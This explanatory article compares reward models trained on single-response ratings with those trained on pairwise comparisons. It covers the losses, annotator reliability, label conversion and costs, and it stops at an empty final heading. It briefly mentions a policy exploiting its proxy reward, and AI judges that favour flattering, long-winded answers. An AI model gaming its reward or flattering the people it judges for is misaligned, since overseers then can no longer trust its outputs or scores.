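# Reward models trained on quality ratings and reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

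## Reward models and the two ways to train them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score used to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts its weights so that later responses score higher. Developers use reward models where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. A program can check a sum or run unit tests on code, but it takes a person to judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers fit the reward model to people's judgements.

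Annotators can rate a single response, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumb up or down, or they can compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model trained on ratings, called a *quality predictor* here, predicts the rating a person would give a response. A reward model trained on comparisons, called a *comparison model*, predicts which of two responses people would choose. Comparison models are the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. The two kinds of model can have identical architectures and still differ in what their scores mean, how much they learn from each label, and how they affect a policy trained against them.

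### From labels to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. In that last step they draw a prompt $x$ from a dataset, the policy $\pi$ writes a response $y$, the reward model scores the pair, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score covers the response as a whole, so a thousand-word answer earns a single number. The usual objective is

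$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the set of prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, the KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point can produce responses that score well but read badly. Human labels affect the policy only through $r_\theta$, so the policy can learn what the annotators cared about only if $r_\theta$ captures it.

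Developers also use reward models outside this loop. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions their use in filtering training data and in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear layer, called the head. The head takes the hidden state at the last token, a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response together, and turns these features, $h(x,y)$, into a score: $r_\theta(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The same design works for ratings and comparisons, and the loss determines which of them the model is trained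 on.

### Two objectives

For ratings, the textbook choice is squared error. Let $s$ be the human rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training minimises the average, over all rated responses, of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rating}}=\tfrac12\big(r_\theta(x,y)-s\big)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rating}}}{\partial r_\theta}=r_\theta(x,y)-s.$$

The derivative is the error, the score minus the rating, so training moves the score toward the rating and stops when the two are equal. When the ratings are thumbs up or down, developers usually replace squared error with cross-entropy. They code the label $z$ as 1 or 0 and read $\sigma(r_\theta)$ as the probability of a thumbs up, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. The derivative becomes $\sigma(r_\theta)-z$, which is again a prediction minus a target.

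Comparisons supply no target for either response, so the loss needs an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ and dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ turns this into

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},\quad\text{which is}\quad \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

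Let $y^+$ be the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator rejected, and write $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)$ for the gap between their scores. Maximum likelihood then means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y^+)}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y^-)}=+(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

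The two derivatives are equal and opposite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model this way as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount, called a prompt offset, to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities, so it doesn't change the loss.

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ weights each pair's gradient. It is close to 0 when the model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, one half when the scores are equal, and close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as implicit hard-example mining, but it is not quite right that the gradients are largest on pairs with similar scores, since badly misordered pairs get more weight.

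### One step of each on the same two responses

For example, a reward model might currently score two responses to the same prompt, A and B, at 2.0 and 1.5. An annotator who rates the responses gives A a 5 and B a 4, and one who compares them chooses A. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, we treat the two scores as parameters that can be adjusted independently and take one gradient step of size 0.1.

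Under squared error, the derivatives are $2.0-5=-3$ for A and $1.5-4=-2.5$ for B, so a step size of 0.1 raises the scores by 0.3 and 0.25. Under Bradley-Terry, the score gap of 0.5 gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$ of being preferred. The derivatives are $0.62-1=-0.38$ for A and $0.38$ for B, so the same step size raises A's score by 0.038 and lowers B's by the same amount.

| | Before | Human rating | After the squared-error step | After the Bradley-Terry step |
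|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.00 | 5 | 2.30 | 2.04 |
| Score of B | 1.50 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| A minus B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| A plus B | 3.50 | 9 | 4.05 | 3.50 |

The two steps move B's score in opposite directions. B is a good response, which the annotator rated 4, and the squared-error step raises its score. The Bradley-Terry step lowers it because the comparison records only that B lost to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the sum of A's and B's scores stays at 3.50 no matter how many steps follow.

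If the scores start at 12.0 and 11.5 instead, squared error lowers both, to 11.30 and 10.75, because both are far above their targets. The Bradley-Terry step still raises the first score by 0.038 and lowers the second by 0.038.

Training with squared error stops changing the scores once they reach 5 and 4. But training on a single comparison keeps widening the gap between the scores, by smaller and smaller amounts, unless other labels or the limits of the network prevent it.

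A real network computes every score from the same weights, so the scores can't vary independently. For a linear head, the squared-error gradient is $(r_\theta-s)\,h(x,y)$, while the Bradley-Terry gradient is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)$. Anything the two responses' features share, including everything that depends only on the prompt, cancels in the Bradley-Terry gradient but remains in the squared-error gradient.

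### What "pointwise" and "pairwise" refer to

Most papers call these models "pointwise" and "pairwise". These terms cover three separate decisions: whether each label rates one response or compares two, whether the loss uses one score or the difference between two, and whether the network reads one response or two at a time.

Authors use "pointwise" and "pairwise" in different senses. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "pointwise" describes a label that records whether a single response satisfies a criterion. In the older literature on search ranking, it describes the loss. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sorts models by output: a pointwise model scores each response separately, and a pairwise model takes two responses and returns the winner. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward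 Models End-to-End* (2026) generalises this last sense to models that read any number $k$ of responses together, with pointwise as $k=1$ and pairwise as $k=2$.

The kind of label a developer collects does not fully determine how the reward model is trained or how many responses it reads at once. A developer with ratings can turn them into comparisons by pairing a highly rated response with a lower-rated one to the same prompt, and then train with Bradley-Terry. Lambert gives the dataset UltraFeedback as an example. Comparisons cannot be turned into ratings, because a choice between two responses does not show what rating either would have received. But a model trained only on comparisons can still read one response at a time. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses "pointwise" for this kind of model, fitted to human choices between images with the Bradley-Terry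 loss, so the term "pointwise reward model" does not by itself indicate which kind of label was used. The paper also states the assumption behind this approach, which is that preference depends on the quality of each image separately and not on any interaction between the two.

The driving-simulation paper *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this misleads. It compares a "pairwise" reward model with a "pointwise" baseline for judging the realism of cars in generated video. Both models train only a head, using the same features from a frozen, pretrained image network. The pairwise model takes the features of two car images together, runs them through the head in both orders, and turns the difference between the two outputs into a probability. The baseline scores each image by itself. On held-out pairs, the pairwise model picked the better image 95% of the time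 and the baseline 91%.

The four-point difference measures the value of reading two images together, not the value of comparisons over ratings, because the baseline was also trained on comparisons. Its preference probability is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, and its loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood on the same kind of preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues made these pairs automatically, without human annotators, by giving the video generator less and less guidance and labelling the crop from the better-guided version as the better one.

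Even that reading needs a caveat, because the baseline's head limits its scores to the range from 0 to 1. Two scores can differ by at most 1, so the probability it assigns to a preference can never exceed $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, even when one item in the pair is obviously better. Reward models for language normally leave the score unbounded. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference this limit explains.

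Zhang and colleagues also trained the video generator against each reward model, on five unusual scenarios such as a car spinning in place or rolling over, for 200 steps each. They report better geometry, texture and lighting with the joint model, and show sample images as evidence. But the two runs differed in how the reward was calculated as well as in the reward model. One run used the raw score, and the other used the share of comparisons that a video won against the 15 other candidates in its group.

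*Robometer* (2026) found the same effect, by a wider margin, in a similar test on robot videos. Its measure of trajectory ranking was 0.325 when the network scored each video separately with Bradley-Terry, and 0.655 when the network could attend to both videos at once. Together, the two results are fair evidence that joint reading helps a model tell two candidates apart, at least for images and video.

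Most reward models don't read responses together because doing so takes more computation and can make the result depend on which response comes first. Scoring 16 responses one at a time takes 16 passes through the network, while comparing every pair takes 120. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes using fewer comparisons by comparing each response only with one fixed response from another model. *Think Before You Score* (2026) found substantial inconsistency when the order was reversed, particularly in smaller models, and uses a model that learns from pairs but scores candidates separately. The head in *ReinDriveGen* avoids order effects by design, since swapping the two images changes the probability from p to 1 − p.

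From here on, the contrast of interest is the one between labels, along with the loss that usually goes with each.

### Two lineages

Predicting human marks is an old practice. In the 1960s, Ellis Page built a program that graded school essays, using regression to fit weights on surface measurements such as length and punctuation to human graders' marks. Machine translation researchers later used the same idea for *quality estimation*, which predicts the score a human judge would give a translation, using the source sentence but no reference translation. Image aesthetics researchers trained similar predictors on photographs that members of the public had rated from 1 to 10. These predictors have the same form as a reward model, though none was meant to provide a training signal for a generator. The closest precedent within reinforcement learning is TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first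 approaches similar to modern RLHF. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, and the system learned a reward model from those scores.

Paired comparison came from psychology and statistics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution, so the chance of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their average impressions. This let him scale qualities that nobody could measure directly, such as the seriousness of crimes. Ernst Zermelo worked out a logistic version for chess tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952.

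The method entered deep reinforcement learning in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games and trained the agent on a reward model fitted to the choices. Over the next five years, OpenAI and others applied the method to language models. In InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data as independent examples. The developers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, as Lambert recounts.

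### The labels behind current open models

Most leading open reward models are trained on comparisons. The clearest example is the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained solely on 26 million comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Language models supplied most of the labels, guided by examples from a much smaller set that human annotators had verified. The best of the eight leads the table of top models in *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four for most prompts. A year later, it was still the strongest of the models that output a plain numerical score in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

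Rating-trained reward models perform respectably. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on ratings and three trained on pairwise comparisons. The rating-trained models have several outputs, one for each attribute that annotators rated, such as helpfulness. One of them, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes and once topped the original RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The table compares two of the rating-trained models with two Skywork models of similar size, using scores from Malik et al. and Liu et al.

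| Model | Main training labels | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million comparisons | 84.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 80,000 comparisons | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 66.5 |

A larger model fitted by regression, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 76.7. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) excluded it from a study of reward models' probabilities because its outputs do not mean the same thing as Bradley-Terry scores.

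The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of the labels. The winner had several hundred times as many comparisons as its predecessor, and that alone could account for its lead. The entries are also not independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Only experiments that hold the data and the network fixed can isolate the effect of the label.

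NVIDIA trains reward models on both kinds of label. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a language model that reads two responses, writes their strengths and weaknesses, then scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. It is rewarded in training when its scores and ranking agree with the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had introduced this training method, along with a public set of human annotations. NVIDIA released the corresponding reward model for its largest system with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

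Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team chose comparisons because their annotators were a mixture of people and language models, and they saw no practical way to hold all of them to one standard for what a given score means. They acknowledge that scoring responses one at a time had worked better elsewhere for labeling by language models.

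## Ratings and comparisons as training data

Annotators who rate responses work from a written description of each level on the scale. Some comparison tasks only let annotators choose one of the two responses, while others ask how strongly they prefer one. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and a tie-free eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work.

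A simple model shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose response $y$ has quality $q(y)$. When annotator $a$ rates it, the label is

$$s_a(y)=\mathrm{round}\big(q(y)+b_a+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $b_a$ is that person's leniency and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. When the same person compares $y_1$ with $y_2$, the label is the sign of $q(y_1)-q(y_2)+\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is another random error. Leniency cancels and nothing gets rounded to a step on a scale, but the label no longer shows how good either response is. Real annotators depart from this model in both tasks.

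### Where ratings go wrong

The Skywork team avoided ratings because annotators use the same scale differently, and the differences can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. They differed this much even though all of them had studied reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again while scoring.

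When all annotators rate the same responses, developers can correct for leniency by subtracting each annotator's average score. But in most training sets, each annotator rates different responses, so a high score may reflect a good response or a lenient annotator.

People also rate inconsistently from one occasion to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored on a 100-point scale, for near-identical exchanges that one person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator scored a greeting and a stock reply 10, 50 and 100. Such instability differs from drift, in which a person's standard steadily tightens or loosens over hundreds of items. Drift is harder to study because, as Ghafouri and colleagues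 note, the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and timestamps that would reveal it.

Coarse rating scales add further error, because two responses of noticeably different quality can both get a 3, while two nearly equal ones on either side of a boundary get a 3 and a 4. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which trains reward models for generated video, attributes the very low agreement in an earlier video dataset with multi-level scores to these boundary cases. It instead asks only whether a video passes or fails on one criterion, which leaves a single boundary to disagree about.

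### Where comparisons go wrong

The order in which responses appear can affect which one annotators choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The same annotators also rated the second response more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, so the gap may come from stronger models having written more of the second responses rather than from position bias. Shuffling the order for each annotator, as Cohere did when evaluating its model *Command A* (2025), stops position from systematically favouring one model.

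Comparisons can be less reliable when the two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Only 29 of the comparisons were slight preferences, so the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers still relied on it in deciding to drop slight preferences from their training data.

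Near-ties are common when both responses come from similar models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how similar the paired responses were in several public datasets. Similar pairs were far more common in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons between responses from related models, than in UltraFeedback.

Inconsistent answers on near-ties do limited harm if they are random. Under Bradley-Terry, two equally good responses should each win half the time, so votes on them should be split. Random mistakes on clearer pairs mostly shrink the differences between scores. If annotators choose the wrong response with probability $\epsilon$, a true preference probability $P$ becomes $\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)P$ in the data. With 30% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66, which still favours the right response. Shen and colleagues tested this on four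 datasets and four base models. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

A forced choice is more damaging when something irrelevant breaks ties the same way every time. The clearest evidence comes from language models used as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave AI judges responses of matched quality and told them to consider only whether each followed the prompt. The judges often gave the responses identical scores when rating them one at a time, but when comparing them they seldom declared a tie and tended to prefer assertive, long-winded and flattering ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges similarly scored responses within 0.4 points of each other on average on a ten-point scale, yet kept naming winners when forced to choose, and often picked a different winner on repeat runs.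 It is unclear how far this carries over to human annotators.

### The same annotators rating and comparing

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is the most useful dataset for comparing the two formats, because the same people gave both kinds of label to the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-step scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose which response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and wrote a justification. The dataset records these choices on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero because annotators could not declare a tie, although they could mark both responses as invalid. The guidelines told them to weigh instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal.

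The vendor, Scale AI, sent each task to between three and five annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each task and rounded their average to a whole number. They removed the 10% of tasks in which those three annotations differed by more than two points, and then the 22% with an average that rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

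| Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Preferences, raw | 0.489 |
| Preferences, three closest annotations, wide spreads removed | 0.843 |
| Preferences, zero averages also removed | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 | 0.791 |

Most of the rise from 0.489 to 0.878 follows from the filtering. Keeping the three closest answers out of five would raise agreement in any dataset, even one full of guesses. After the last step, all the annotations kept for a pair also favour the same response. Since the scale has no zero, annotations within two points of each other can disagree on direction only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s. Three such labels average a third or minus a third, which rounds to zero, and the last step drops those pairs. The 0.878 therefore describes agreement on how strong the preference is, among pairs whose remaining annotations all agree on its direction. For a new pair, 0.489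 is the better estimate of agreement between two annotators picked at random.

This also weakens the comparison with ratings. HelpSteer2's ratings went through outlier removal too, so 0.791 should be compared with the filtered preference figures. But the team also discarded close preference pairs, and it did not discard responses with middling ratings. The preference figure from before the close pairs were removed, 0.843, is a fairer match. It is only slightly higher than 0.791, and the difference could come from the different scales.

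The overall preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings were strongly correlated (0.90). Annotators always rated the responses just before choosing the better one, and someone who has given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the second. They also saw both responses while rating, so the ratings were already partly comparisons. Ratings and preferences would probably agree less if they came from separate groups of annotators, or from the same people weeks apart.

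When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-step scale. That is plausible, but the procedure would produce many consistent preferences by chance. If annotators saw no difference and chose randomly between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. Among four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. Among five, at least three would always agree, and the procedure keeps those three. The instruction to prefer the shorter response would add agreement that has little to do with helpfulness. The 45.5% therefore doesn't show how much finer the comparisons were.

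### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Separate groups of annotators contradict each other far more. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowd workers rate responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare them, with ties allowed. They pooled three people's labels for each item and checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. The table gives the share of 500 pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

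| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats give different results for about 59% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. In most of these cases, the responses tied in one format but not the other. This is unsurprising, since the workers rated about 80% of responses above 4 and gave many of them the top score. The preference was reversed in 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats.

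The format probably isn't responsible for all of this disagreement. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions would agree on 33% of pairs, and these agreed on 41%, so the labels were very noisy. The study needed a control in which a second group repeated the labeling in the same format. It has something close to that, because workers also rated both responses side by side on the same 1 to 7 scale. These ratings disagreed with the single-response ratings on 58% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between crowd workers would produce much the same number, though Bansal and colleagues conclude that seeing two responses together changes what people attend to.

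Professional annotators also contradict themselves, though less drastically. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each translation in several ways. In one format, they marked the errors in a single translation, and a formula converted these into a score. In another, they saw two translations and said which was better. The two formats agreed on the winner, or on a tie, for about 55% of segments. Agreement was about 64% when annotators marked errors in both formats and the only difference was whether they saw one translation or two at once. Song and colleagues had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made the translations hard to rank.

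Averaging removes much of the conflict. For whole translation systems, the formats in Song and colleagues' study produced the same winner in nine of ten pairs, and the exception was not statistically significant. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human comparisons of the same items. A reward model also averages over many labels, so it can tolerate a lot of random contradiction, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference in what does well under each format.

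### Whether people judge better by comparing

Thurstone's method is based on the idea that people judge two things more reliably by comparing them than by judging each alone. Song and colleagues cite several studies that support this idea, in which teachers assessed students' writing more consistently by comparing scripts.

Zhao and colleagues provide the cleanest test on one set of items. Their experts rated all the paintings in their category, rested for two days, and then compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on those pairs. Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.306 for ratings and 0.373 for comparisons. All five experts gave the same answer on 28.7% of pairs by rating and 42.4% by comparing. The comparisons always came second, so familiarity with the paintings may have increased agreement. Song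 and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for plain comparison. Their measure of agreement rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese-to-English translation and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English-to-German.

By contrast, Lian and colleagues found that five annotators agreed more when they passed or failed single videos (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than when they compared two (0.35). The pass-fail task was easier. It needs a single decision on one criterion, and many videos clearly pass or fail, whereas two videos made from the same prompt may be almost equally good. Comparisons do seem to make people more consistent than multi-level scales do, but a simple enough question about one item can make them more consistent still.

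Ratings and comparisons can differ in more than consistency. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B and yet put a higher number on B. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, then set a higher price on the second. Christopher Hsee found a related effect with two second-hand dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, so people who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one.

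Something similar may happen with text. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense one down. A comparison can expose a missing fact that nobody would notice in a single answer. It can also give weight to differences that would never bother someone who sees only one answer, as most chatbot users do. Wang and colleagues recount a similar finding from survey research. In 1985, Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick found that ratings and rankings gave much the same overall picture of people's values but captured different aspects of them.

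### Turning one kind of label into the other

Ratings are easy to convert into pairs, but the conversion loses information, as UltraFeedback shows. The dataset has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response on four attributes from 1 to 10. Developers later averaged each response's four ratings, took the response with the highest average, and paired it with one of the other three at random.

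Suppose the four responses to a prompt have average ratings of 9.0, 8.75, 6.0 and 2.5. The pair might be 9.0 against 8.75 or 9.0 against 2.5, and standard Bradley-Terry training treats the two identically. The pair doesn't record that 6.0 beat 2.5, or that two of the responses were excellent. If the averages were 4.0, 3.75, 3.0 and 1.5, the preference label would be the same. Errors in the ratings also carry over into the pair, and picking the highest-rated of four responses tends to select one that GPT-4 happened to overrate.

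The HelpSteer2 team converted their own ratings into pairs this way and found the pairs "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people who rate responses individually are not thinking about which they would choose. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable, and no conversion rule can recover that preference from the scores. The team did not test this hypothesis separately. Conversion also can't be the only reason that pairs turn out weak. According to Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did little better than chance on RewardBench's hard chat questions whether it was trained on UltraFeedback's converted pairs or on HH-RLHF's original human comparisons.

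Lian and colleagues keep some of the absolute information when they convert ratings into pairs. They treat every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even when the two came from different prompts. A hundred passes and a hundred failures give 10,000 possible pairs, though these contain no more human judgement than the original 200 labels. Reward models trained on such pairs did about as well as those trained on pairs from the same prompt, and the method can use prompts that have only one video. The method works only if a pass means the same thing for an easy prompt as for a hard one.

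Going from comparisons to ratings takes some actual ratings. Zhao and colleagues fitted a latent quality $q_i$ to each painting from its wins and losses, and then used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors. The anchors fixed $a$ and $b$ in

$$\hat s_i = 1+4\,\sigma(aq_i+b),$$

which places every painting on the 1 to 5 scale. Without the anchors, two different fitting methods drifted apart, and the average gap between their scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points. The approach suits a fixed collection in which every item links to every other through a chain of comparisons. Responses to different prompts usually have no such links, so each prompt would need anchors of its own.

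### Ties and strength of preference

Ties and graded preferences put back some of what a plain choice leaves out. Standard Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, and Bansal and colleagues, like many others, simply discarded tied pairs before training. Lian and colleagues instead count a tie as half a win for each side, so the loss on a tied pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

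The loss for a tie is lowest at $\Delta=0$, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. They use it for two videos that both passed but not for two that both failed, because one failure can be much worse than another. The Davidson model, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check, instead gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two scores are equal.

For strength, Wang and colleagues compared two losses. With $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", they are

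$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss, from Meta's Llama 2, keeps the gradient large until the gap between the scores exceeds $m$. The scaled loss counts a "much better" comparison three times and sets no target for the gap. When the scores are equal and $m=3$, the gradient on each score has size 0.95 under the margin loss and 1.5 under the scaled loss, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The scaled loss produced the better reward model when training started from scratch.

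Many developers collect the strength of annotators' preferences and then ignore it. Lambert notes that Anthropic reduced its eight-point labels to a simple choice between two responses for training. *Command A* reports that preference strength made no difference to how models ranked in its evaluations, though collecting it helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

These richer labels also bring back the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, because people use the same scale differently. One annotator may choose "much better" where another chooses "better", which is part of why raw agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was only moderate. People also differ in how often they declare ties. Some of Zhao and colleagues' experts never declared one, while another did so on 25.7% of pairs.

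### What the labels cost

Rating $k$ responses to a prompt takes $k$ judgements, and comparing every pair takes $k(k-1)/2$. Two responses take two ratings or one comparison, three take three of either, and nine take 9 ratings or 36 comparisons. Not every pair has to be compared, since $k-1$ well-chosen comparisons are enough to connect all the responses directly or indirectly.

Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 on comparisons. Rating a painting on all five aspects took an average of about 34 seconds and comparing a pair took 42, so nearly all of the difference came from the number of pairs, 612 for each set of 50 paintings. The comparisons did produce a more stable ranking. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, and the corresponding correlation for ratings was 0.791. A trial with an AI judge suggested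 that far fewer comparisons would have given almost the same ranking.

AI labels show the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They ran each comparison twice, once in each order, to catch position bias, so the price per query was almost the same for both formats. Comparing saves money when the alternative is slow. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking every error. Human labels are expensive in either format, and Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000.

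### Feedback from ordinary use

Chatbots normally give one response to each message, so a user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down is rating that response, not comparing it with another. Developers can train a quality predictor directly on these ratings with the cross-entropy loss. To get a comparison, they have to generate a second response and persuade the user to read both, as OpenAI occasionally does with ChatGPT. Image generators such as Midjourney are an exception because they show several images for each prompt, so the user's selection is already a comparison.

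A developer could still train a comparison model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by pairing liked responses with disliked ones from other conversations, as Lian and colleagues do with videos. But their annotators judged against a shared criterion, which users don't have. A thumbs down may mean that the response was bad, that the request was impossible, or that the user is hard to please. Users also rate only their own conversations, and most never rate any. A quality predictor trained on the same ratings has the same problem. Subtracting each person's average works when everyone rates the same items, but here it can't distinguish a demanding user from one who asks difficult questions.

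## What the scores of each model mean

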